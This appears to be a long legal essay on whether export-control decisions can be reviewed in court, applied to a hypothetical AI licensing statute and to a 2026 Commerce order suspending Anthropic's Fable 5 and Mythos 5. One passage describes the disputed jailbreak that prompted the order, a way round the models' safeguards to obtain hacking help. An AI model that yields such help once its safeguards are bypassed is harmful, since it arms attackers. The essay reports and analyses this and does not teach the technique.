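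Ognian Bozarov's lawyers argued that the Export Administration Act (EAA) was invalid because Congress had let the Secretary of Commerce decide what people could export and had stopped courts from reviewing those decisions. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the indictment, but the Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal in *United States of America v. Ognian Bozarov* (1992).

The appeals court had to decide why Congress must supply an intelligible principle. Bozarov said the principle lets judges check whether the official obeyed Congress, which they cannot do if Congress bars review. The government said it directs the official and lets Congress itself check whether he obeyed. Judge Dorothy Nelson thought the government had the better argument. The Supreme Court had enforced review bars many times, and in *Briscoe v. Bell* (1977) it had expressly approved one in the Voting Rights Act, though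 nobody in that case had argued about delegation. She read *Yakus* and similar cases as counting judicial review in a statute's favour but not requiring it. Justice Marshall had called review a necessity in *Touby*, but only one other justice joined him. She thought the majority in that case had probably looked for a way to allow review in order to avoid the constitutional issue.

Foreign policy strengthened the government's case. Judge Nelson worried that one appeals court might allow an export of computer equipment and another forbid it.

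She then pointed out that an exporter could still bring a constitutional claim, for example if the Secretary refused every application from a minority group. An exporter could also claim that the Secretary had exceeded his powers, for example by controlling goods for some reason other than national security, foreign policy or a domestic shortage. Because courts could still review both kinds of claim, she concluded that the bar on review did not make the delegation invalid. A footnote limited the holding to the EAA.

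*Bozarov* is the government's best authority for an AI licensing law that bars judicial review, but only part of its reasoning would carry over. The EAA required the Secretary to check whether goods were available abroad, coordinate with allies, review the list periodically, meet deadlines and report to Congress, while the hypothetical AI statute has one sentence about the national interest. Concerns about conflicting foreign policy matter much less when a company wants to sell a model to Americans. Blocking claims that the Secretary had exceeded her powers would also remove one of the court's two safeguards. The government argued in 1992 that such claims were unavailable, and Judge Nelson answered that exporters had no other way into court. That answer is less secure after the Supreme Court's 2025 nuclear-waste ruling.

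Challenges to the munitions statute have also failed. In *United States v. Kuok*, the Ninth Circuit rejected a nondelegation claim because delegations in foreign affairs get even broader deference (summarised by Willamette University, 2012). The Second Circuit upheld the same statute in *United States v. Henry*, according to Patterson Belknap's *Second Circuit Affirms Constitutionality of Arms Export Control Act*.

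### One missing word

The review that Judge Nelson relied on came from a case about two machines for polishing silicon wafers used to make computer chips. William Dart had helped arrange their sale to Czechoslovakia. Customs agents seized them at Los Angeles airport because a firm had upgraded them to resemble a model too advanced for export there. Informants had taped 30 conversations among the participants, none of which directly incriminated Dart. After five days of hearings, an administrative law judge cleared him. A month later an Assistant Secretary of Commerce, who had not heard the witnesses, found that Dart had known about the licence requirement, fined him $150,000 and banned him from exporting for 15 years.

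The statute allowed the Secretary to "affirm, modify, or vacate" the hearing officer's decision, and made his order final and "not subject to judicial review". The Assistant Secretary called his order a modification. In *William Carlton Dart v. United States of America* (1988), Judge Mikva held for the D.C. Circuit that it was a reversal, which Congress had not authorised. The bar on review therefore did not apply, since it covered only orders that affirmed, modified or vacated. The court cancelled the penalty and sent the case back.

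Mikva gave two reasons for thinking that Congress had not meant to shield plain violations of a statute from review. First, such violations are rare, and a court can usually settle the legal point once without studying the facts of each case, so hearing these claims would not bring back the flood of lawsuits that a review bar is meant to prevent. Second, when Congress limits an official's power, judges assume that it expects them to enforce the limit unless it clearly indicates otherwise.

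The *Dart* ruling did not help exporters with ordinary complaints about evidence or reasoning, and Mikva did not need to decide Dart's constitutional claims. In a case about Iran Air, the D.C. Circuit (1993) explained that *Dart* bars the agency head from rejecting a hearing officer's findings of fact but lets the agency head correct the officer's reading of the law.

### A spinning mill in Xinjiang

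Two decisions in July 2022 showed how little of this review is available to exporters under ECRA. The first came after FedEx paid $500,000 to settle 53 alleged violations, which occurred because its screening software missed customers whose names did not exactly match the government's list. FedEx then sued to stop the Commerce Department from holding carriers liable for shipments they did not know were illegal. It argued that Congress had ruled out only review under the APA, so a court should simply ask whether the department had exceeded its authority. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), the D.C. Circuit rejected that argument because it would recreate the APA suit that Congress had ruled out. FedEx had to show that the department had plainly violated a limit set by Congress, and it could not, since the act's civil provision on aiding violations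 does not mention knowledge.

Eleven days later the same court decided the case of Changji Esquel, which runs a textile mill in the Chinese region of Xinjiang. In 2020 the Commerce Department concluded that the mill used forced labour from Muslim minorities, so it put the company on its Entity List, which bars foreign parties from receiving American exports without a licence. The company denied using forced labour and also had a good textual argument. ECRA tells the Secretary to list foreigners who threaten security under a policy statement that covers weapons, terrorism, hostile military programmes and critical infrastructure, while human rights appear in a different paragraph.

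Judge Katsas rejected this argument in the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). He reasoned that another provision of ECRA lets the Secretary take "any other action as is necessary to carry out" the act unless some law prohibits it, and no law prohibited listing a company for human rights abuses. The omission that Changji Esquel relied on could not be the clear and mandatory prohibition that an ultra vires claim requires. Katsas also gave the government extra deference because the case involved foreign affairs.

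The company also argued that the department had broken its own rule, which requires "specific and articulable facts" before it lists anyone. Katsas doubted that ultra vires review covers regulations. Even if it does, he wrote, judges conducting it do not examine the evidence or the agency's explanation. He was ruling only on a request for a temporary order, and the company's due process claim was not before him, so the decision leaves open how much notice and evidence the Constitution requires before a listing.

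Under an exemption worded like ECRA's, the AI developer's complaint about ignored test results would fail, as the company's complaint about evidence did. The protein-design complaint would probably fail too, because a debatable reading of "general-purpose" is not an extreme error. The complaint about the developer's own offices would survive because the hypothetical statute expressly forbids that order.

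Congress could remove even that claim with different wording. The D.C. Circuit now allows ultra vires review only if Congress has not expressly barred all judicial review. ECRA passes that test because it mentions only the APA, but a clause stopping courts from reviewing "any determination" might not. The test is hard to reconcile with *Dart*, an older case in which the court reviewed an order that was expressly "not subject to judicial review." A developer would rely on *Dart* to argue for review.

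*BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney 2025) raises the concern that courts will decide for themselves what "national security" means now that *Chevron* has been overruled. That is less likely in a suit over an export licence than in most other suits, because ECRA excludes section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, the basis of *Loper Bright*, and the D.C. Circuit had already held that ultra vires review favours the agency more than *Chevron* did.

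### Encryption code as an export

In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon, because foreign governments could use it to hide their messages from American intelligence. Programmers needed a licence to export such software, and under rules issued in 1996, posting it on the internet could count as an export. Three of them sued and added a free speech argument that the Mandels and Bozarov had not made.

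Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that includes the source code for several encryption programs, needed an export licence. The department told him it did not. He then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department decided that the diskette was on the munitions list.

In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal judge in Washington, D.C., held that the 1989 amendment barred Karn's APA claim but still considered his constitutional claims. The judge assumed that the code was speech and ruled for the government, reasoning that the government was controlling what the code could do on a computer, regardless of any ideas it expressed. While Karn appealed, President Clinton moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, where the controls rested on IEEPA because the EAA had lapsed. In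 1997 the D.C. Circuit sent the case back for the judge to consider whether Karn could now use the APA. The government relaxed its rules in 2000, and no appeals court ruled on his claims.

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish the code with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him that he needed a licence. He won in the trial court and again, by two votes to one, in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Judge Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The licensing system therefore restrained speech in advance, and it gave officials far too much discretion. They could refuse a licence whenever they thought publication inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, they faced no firm deadline once a case went to the President,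 and applicants could not get a court to review a refusal.

Fletcher stressed that the holding was narrow and that much software is not expressive. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought that exporting source code is conduct, because the code is mainly a way of making a computer do something. The full court soon withdrew the decision to rehear the case. Before it could rule, the government changed its regulations in January 2000 to let people publish most encryption source code as long as they notified officials. The case went back to the trial court, and a later attempt to revive it failed. The 1999 opinion is therefore not precedent, though lawyers still cite its reasoning.

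The ruling that remains in force is *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter containing the code but needed a licence for the electronic version. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate with one another. It added that the government could regulate code under intermediate scrutiny, the standard the Supreme Court later used for TikTok, because code also has a function. The rules had just changed, and the court sent the case back without deciding whether the new rules met that standard or whether the licensing procedure, the main defect in Bernstein's case, was adequate.

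### Licensing speech without a judge

Judges are suspicious of speech licences because they let an official silence someone before a court has decided whether the speech is lawful. Ronald Freedman showed a film in a Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's censors, though the state conceded that they would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction because the system gave exhibitors too little protection if the censors rejected a film.

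The Court set out the procedure a state must follow to license films. The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. Any ban before the judge rules must be brief and only preserve the status quo, and the judge must decide promptly. A system that leaves a refusal in place until the exhibitor sues does not satisfy this test.

In *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court considered an Ohio city's ordinance that let the mayor decide which newspapers could put vending boxes on public pavements, subject to any terms he thought "necessary and reasonable". The Court held, by four votes to three, that a newspaper could challenge the ordinance without first applying for a permit or proving that the mayor had abused his power. Justice Brennan explained that the mayor could refuse a permit by saying only that a box was not in the public interest, and that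 a newspaper hoping for a permit might soften its coverage of him. A developer whose chief executive had criticised the President could similarly argue that a "national interest" standard invites punishment, without proving the Secretary's motive.

If these free speech cases applied, the bar on judicial review would itself be a reason to strike down the AI statute. The nondelegation cases, by contrast, leave open whether a loose standard must be subject to court review. The government would mainly reply that a safety licence is not aimed at speech and that *Freedman* concerned censors who judged the content of films.

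*Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) gives the second reply some support. The Court held that a city did not need *Freedman*'s procedures to issue permits for large events in its parks, because officials were not judging the content of speech. But it still required standards that would guide the official and make the decision "subject to effective judicial review". A statute with a vague test and a bar on review would have trouble meeting that lower requirement too. The first reply depends on a distinction in *Lakewood*, where Brennan accepted that a city may give officials discretion over building permits, even though newspapers need buildings, because people do not commonly construct buildings to express themselves. The dispute over AI is largely about whether releasing a model is more like running a newspaper or constructing an office building.

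National security does not automatically defeat a First Amendment objection. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication, and the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The information was about as dangerous as any a model might provide, but officials had to persuade a judge before they could suppress it.

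### Are models or their outputs speech?

No appeals court has settled whether the First Amendment protects the output of an AI model. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson argue that it does, because companies choose through training what their models will produce, and because users have their own rights to receive information and to write with any tools they like. On this view, it matters little that no human wrote a particular sentence. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects video games, even though players partly determine what happens in them.

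Peter Salib, also a law professor, argues the opposite. He says the developer does not know what its model will write and often would not endorse it, while the user asks the question but does not write the answer. He reasons that if nobody with constitutional rights is saying anything, there is no speech to protect, and a right to listen cannot create any. Volokh and his co-authors have a reasonable answer, since Americans have a recognised right to receive foreign propaganda even when its authors have no First Amendment rights.

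Judges have been cautious about extending speech protection to AI. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expressive. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, wondered whether the same would be true if the company left the choice to an AI system and no person decided what counted as objectionable. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's suit over a chatbot her son had used before his suicide, said she was not yet prepared to hold that the chatbot's words were speech. The judge did let the company argue that its users had a right to receive them. The case settled, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

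A developer would argue that published weights resemble Junger's code, because researchers download them, study them and share modified versions. The government would reply that Junger's students could read his program, while nobody can learn an idea directly from reading billions of numbers. The government has the stronger argument if the weights are considered alone. Its argument is weaker if the developer publishes them with its code and a paper about its methods, because a licence requirement that held up the whole release would also stop material that is plainly speech.

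The government's safety reason for refusing a licence could also help a developer challenge the refusal. Suppose the Secretary refused a licence because the model gave instructions for making a nerve agent. The danger comes from the model's output, so the developer could argue that the Secretary was regulating content. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court applied demanding scrutiny to a ban on training terrorist groups because whether someone broke the law depended on what they said. It still upheld the ban by six votes to three, with considerable deference to the government's judgment of the danger. A court might likewise uphold a refusal based on nerve agent instructions, but it would be much less likely to uphold one based on unwelcome answers about politics.

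The developer of the protein-design system would have the weakest speech claim of any AI company, because its model produces molecular sequences for laboratories, not essays or conversation. A company that wanted to release a general-purpose chatbot to the public would have the strongest claim. Courts would probably treat some of that release as speech but still allow a licensing system aimed at specified physical dangers if it had real standards and quick access to a judge. Congress could provide both, as it did with a direct appeal for TikTok, but the Secretary's decisions would then be reviewable.

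## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

The encryption disputes of the 1990s were about code that programmers wanted to publish. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the same body of law to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, AI models that never left the company's servers. It was the first time the US government had used export controls to take a commercial AI product off the market, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The order lasted eighteen days. Anthropic did not challenge it in court, and a customer that sued dropped its case two weeks later.

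### Eighteen days

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told the head of the National Security Agency to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", with the help of classified tests of hacking ability. He also gave several departments 60 days to design a "voluntary framework". Under it, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

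Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer had very little legal effect. It restricted only what officials could read into section 3, while another clause preserved all of agencies' existing statutory powers and a third denied anyone a right to enforce the order in court. When the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under ECRA ten days later, Anthropic could not sue on the ground that the President had promised otherwise.

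At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The department uses such letters to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a stated export. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered users abroad, foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a non-profit group filed in a later lawsuit. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

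Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Hundreds of millions of people had been able to use Fable 5. Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, lost access too.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. It let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, attributed the change to steps Anthropic had taken to address the risks. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

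In a third letter, dated 30 June, Lutnick ended the restrictions on both models, writing that a licence was "no longer required for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of either (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The Cato Institute's Londoño (2026) notes in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that Fable 5 returned with new guardrails, which limit what it can do and pass requests to weaker models more often.

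### Two accounts of the flaw

The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Its fullest public explanation came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, and is summarised by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and obtain something he compared to a working cyber weapon. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused, and the export order was a last resort.

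Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account. The company said that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any trick. Before release, Anthropic and outside testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities. The company expected somebody to find one eventually.

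Both accounts have gaps. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 shows that the demonstration was unimpressive, but not that the same technique would fail on harder targets. The government published no test results. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, according to S&P Global (2026). When members pressed him on who did the evaluation, he pointed to a testing centre elsewhere in the department.

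The two sides also differ over whether Anthropic had a real chance to respond. Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Their letter, Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked whether anyone had first requested a voluntary pause, whether Anthropic had seen the facts behind the order, and whether models that remained on sale had the same abilities. In an APA suit, a judge could have required the department to produce a record that answered such questions.

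### The letter's two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on one regulation and one section of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Whether a model is "technology" is debatable. The statute defines the word as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Lutnick did not identify any such item. The Biden administration had controlled model weights in a January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would rescind. According to the law firm, neither administration had previously treated a whole model as controlled technology.

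The four House members also raised a procedural objection. They understood section 4817 to require consultation between departments and public notice before officials identify something as an emerging technology. Kessler answered in July that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the same process as licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. That fairly describes ordinary practice, but it does not really answer the members' question of how the models had become a controlled technology in the first place. The government could make a better reply by pointing to the word "interim", since a temporary control would be of little use against an urgent danger if officials had to invite public comment first.

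The regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that Fable 5's reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for that worry. The order's scope is the problem, because Lutnick applied it to every foreign national, so Anthropic needed a licence for a Canadian programmer just as it did for a Russian officer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* contrasts the order with the usual is-informed letter, which covers chip sales to named Chinese customers and often precedes a public rule.

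The government could defend the wider scope by citing the word "diversion" in the regulation. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account in another country or borrow someone else's, so a ban on Chinese users alone could be evaded. This is a serious argument for some controls outside China, but it is harder to apply to Anthropic's foreign researchers in the United States, whom the company had already hired and could supervise. Lutnick exempted those researchers for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

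### Is using a model an export?

Both grounds depend on Anthropic having exported something. The regulations count as exports both sending an item out of the country and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export". Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a request to computers Anthropic runs and receives a reply. The weights and source code stay where they are.

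Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the department might have meant to control. The weights fit the regulations best, because anyone who obtained them could run a copy. But a control on weights would have left ordinary customers unaffected and applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including people the company needed to repair the flaw.

The model's replies are another possibility. The definition of technology covers information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so sending a foreigner instructions for a controlled hacking tool might well be an export. A control on those replies would be much narrower than the June order. It would also be hard to find in Lutnick's letter, since he named the two models and no category of output, according to an essay on the *Harvard Law Review*'s blog, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

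That leaves access itself, which is what the order stopped, and on this point the department's own guidance is against the department. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export control bureau treated remote use of software on someone else's servers as outside export controls, provided that no technology or source code changed hands. Mayer Brown says the opinions are still on the bureau's website and that companies rely on them widely. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that a "release" has to reveal the underlying technology, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

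Congress seems to have had the same understanding. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein take this as a sign that existing law does not cover such use. The bill is useful but inconclusive evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about what the law already covers, and courts give limited weight to bills that only one chamber has approved.

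The department's strongest answer is distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers such as DeepSeek of copying its models' abilities this way. If questioning a model can transfer its valuable abilities, giving access to it looks more like a release than giving access to an accounting program does. The Harvard essay replies that distillation resembles reverse engineering from object code, which the rules tolerate. That reply understates the difference in scale, since developers have strong reasons to distil and can automate it. Distillation could justify limits on bulk use or on accounts linked to rival laboratories. But because it takes so many questions, it does not explain why one question from a Canadian lawyer would be an export.

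The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have used an exemption for software that is already widely available. That defence seems weaker, because Anthropic had made a service widely available while keeping the software to itself. The exemption would suit a developer that publishes its model weights.

### What a court could have reviewed

If Anthropic had sued the following Monday, ECRA's exemption from the APA would have barred any claim that the department had given no reasons or ignored the safety testing. The company would have had to bring an ultra vires claim instead and, under *Changji Esquel*, show that the department had plainly violated the statute.

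This standard suits Anthropic's case badly. Anthropic's best arguments rest on the 2016 rule and the advisory opinions, but the D.C. Circuit doubts that ultra vires review covers an agency's breach of its own regulations. Anthropic could have argued from the statute that answering a customer's question is not an export in any sense, and in an ordinary case a judge would probably have agreed. Under the narrower test, the judge could have found the department's view wrong, but not wrong enough to rule against it. An objection to the lack of public notice would have met the same obstacle, along with ECRA's catch-all power to take other necessary action.

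Anthropic might have done better in California, where it is based, because the Ninth Circuit in *Bozarov* left room for claims that the Secretary had exceeded his powers. But the Supreme Court narrowed such claims in its 2025 nuclear-waste ruling, and *Bozarov* interpreted a different act.

The Harvard essay finds that IEEPA, the emergency statute in the tariff case, would have been an even weaker basis for the order, partly because it protects the exchange of "informational materials", which may include a model's replies. The Treasury already uses IEEPA to bar some cloud services for Russia, but the statute has no exemption from the APA. By relying on ECRA instead, Lutnick got much more protection from judicial review, although ECRA's rules had never covered cloud services.

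Anthropic could still have brought constitutional claims. It could have relied on *Ralls* to demand the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. It had customer contracts at stake and said it had received no written details. The government would have answered that it may act first in an emergency and listen afterwards, and that it had listened during the negotiations.

Anthropic could also have claimed retaliation. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove the company, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar orders against comparable models. But Amazon's warning gave officials a reason unrelated to that dispute. On 26 June the government also asked OpenAI to hold back a new model, which makes it harder to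 argue that officials singled out Anthropic. A judge would probably have let the claim go forward, but its outcome would have depended on internal messages that Anthropic had not seen.

The riskiest option was to keep the models running and, if prosecuted, challenge the order as a defence. The Ninth Circuit had refused to allow exporters that kind of defence in *Spawr* and *Mandel*, though neither case concerned an order against a single company.

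### The customer that sued

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, sells software built on Anthropic's models that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. Some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington, in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company that falls behind during a suspension cannot catch up later. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped enforcement while the case continued.

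MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under ECRA, IEEPA and the APA. The ECRA claim was the difficult one because Legion had sued in the circuit that had rejected the same kind of argument from FedEx. The IEEPA claim let Legion invoke that statute's protection for informational materials, but Lutnick had not based the order on IEEPA.

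Legion first had to show standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The injury was clear enough, but causation was less so, because the order applied to foreign nationals and Anthropic had chosen to turn the models off for everybody. If a customer with only American staff had sued, the government might have argued that Anthropic caused the injury. The customer could have answered that the shutdown was the predictable result of an order Anthropic could not otherwise obey. Legion had an easier argument. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion's Canadian team lost access at once, and the order barred those people whatever Anthropic did about Americans. A court could also have remedied the injury, because Anthropic would almost certainly have restored the service if a judge had cancelled the order.

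Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which raised the question of whether the case was moot. Federal courts do not decide cases in which the plaintiff no longer needs anything from them. In a motion from an unrelated 2026 case, published by Courthouse News, government lawyers relied on a Supreme Court ruling that a case is moot once challengers have "the precise relief that [they] requested". Legion had asked for an end to the order, and the withdrawal ended it. A claim for lost income might have prevented the suit from becoming moot, but the APA does not allow claims for money damages.

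Legion could have argued that the department withdrew the order only to avoid a ruling, or relied on the exception for short-lived orders that the D.C. Circuit applied in *Ralls*. It would have had difficulty showing that another order was likely to restrict a model it depended on, though Kessler's July testimony that the bureau still had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models would have helped.

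The court never had to decide because Legion voluntarily dropped its claims, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* on 7 July. A company that does this can ordinarily sue again, but Legion had little reason to once the order was lifted.

### How the order escaped review

ECRA left some claims open to judicial review, so courts could have examined parts of the order. No court did, for reasons that would also apply to many future orders.

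Time was one reason, because eighteen days is enough for a trial judge to rule on an emergency request but not for an appeal, let alone a full judgment. Even the accelerated TikTok case took about eight months. An official who expects to lose can withdraw an order before the judge rules and then issue another for the next model.

Secrecy further delayed any challenge. The department does not publish is-informed letters, and Anthropic's statement on 12 June did not name the statute. Rozenshtein, writing three days later, had to infer which law the government was using. Bloomberg published the leaked letter on 16 June, and Legion sued a week later. Without the leak, an outside plaintiff would have had to guess the order's legal basis.

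Anthropic had the strongest claim against the order but also the most to gain from settling. It complied, said it disagreed, and called the matter a misunderstanding. When reporters asked about Legion's suit, it referred them to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership". Rozenshtein observed that the government also wanted a quick end, because a long ban could shake confidence in American AI companies. Anthropic was already suing the Trump administration over the Pentagon's designation, but a suit over the export order was unlikely to succeed under ECRA and could have damaged talks that looked likely to restore the models within weeks. The same officials would also be deciding about its next models. The limits on judicial review therefore both blocked claims and gave Anthropic more reason to settle privately, which left no ruling for other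 developers to cite.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the day of the second letter to Anthropic. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it instead released them to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a post, and OpenAI described it as a short-term step. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release.

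A court would have had even less to review here than in Anthropic's case, because the government had issued no order. The APA covers only final agency action, which normally must have legal consequences, and OpenAI could lawfully have refused the request. A developer could cite *Vullo*, the case about the insurance regulator, to argue that a request made two weeks after the Anthropic order was really a threat. But the developer would have to bring that claim itself, and OpenAI had agreed to the request.

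The administration then finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for. An unnamed White House official confirmed this on 3 August but would not describe the contents. The official said the framework was not classified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". According to Protect Democracy, the government has shared the terms with selected AI companies. It has not published the terms, the participants or the legal basis. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers.

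On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the text under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records and sue if an agency withholds them. It also asked for the participants' names, the terms they had accepted, the legal authority, and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not for the classified tests. On 1 September it sued in Washington, telling the court that the agencies had not given a substantive response (Protect Democracy, 2026). It asked for a preliminary injunction, arguing that the information goes stale within weeks as companies release new models. As of 2 September, its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), listed only the group's own filings.

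"Courts cannot review action they cannot identify", the group argues in its complaint. The suit is meant to remove that obstacle first and does not challenge the framework itself. If the group wins, the agencies could still withhold some material, such as confidential business information. But a rejected applicant for trusted-partner status might learn what test it had failed and whether that test had a basis in any statute.

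### The argument over "de facto licensing"

Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system that Congress never authorised. Officials decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early, and when the public may have it. He accepts that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he is concerned that nobody outside the government can tell. He writes that an administration could secretly give one political party's organisation early access to a powerful model and refuse the other's.

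Londoño reaches a similar conclusion, though his libertarian institute opposes pre-approval of AI models. He compares the system unfavourably with the Food and Drug Administration, which works under an act of Congress, gives public reasons and allows appeals, whereas the White House's process is "essentially undisputable". Nobody outside the process knows why Fable 5 was judged too dangerous to sell and then safe enough on 30 June.

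The administration responds that participation is voluntary. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", though he expected more rules on model releases. When a member asked at the same hearing how the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had ways to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the June order's path. His reply is the best evidence for Conner's label, because he is the official in charge and he tied the voluntary process to a penalty. Just Security offers a more sympathetic explanation, that without broader safety rules the department may have no tool except one-off private letters.

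"Licensing" still overstates the government's legal power in two respects. A developer that ignores the framework breaks no law unless the department sends it a letter, whereas a licensing statute would make it an offence to release a model without permission. And because the letter rests on export law, it can restrict access only for foreign users. The June order shut down Fable 5 for Americans because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else. A developer that verified its customers' citizenship or residence could have kept serving Americans while the order was in force, though it would have lost its foreign business and much of its research staff's time.

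## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic: two courts, two statutes

Anthropic never challenged the June export order, but it was already suing the Pentagon in a separate dispute. In August 2026 a federal judge in California held that officials had punished the company for its public statements. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld a nearly identical decision that the same officials had made on the same day under a different statute. Both courts examined the government's security judgment because Congress had allowed court challenges under each statute.

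### A contract and an ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history. Since March 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used a version of Claude built for national security customers. The terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon asked for a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, saying that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law had not anticipated AI surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

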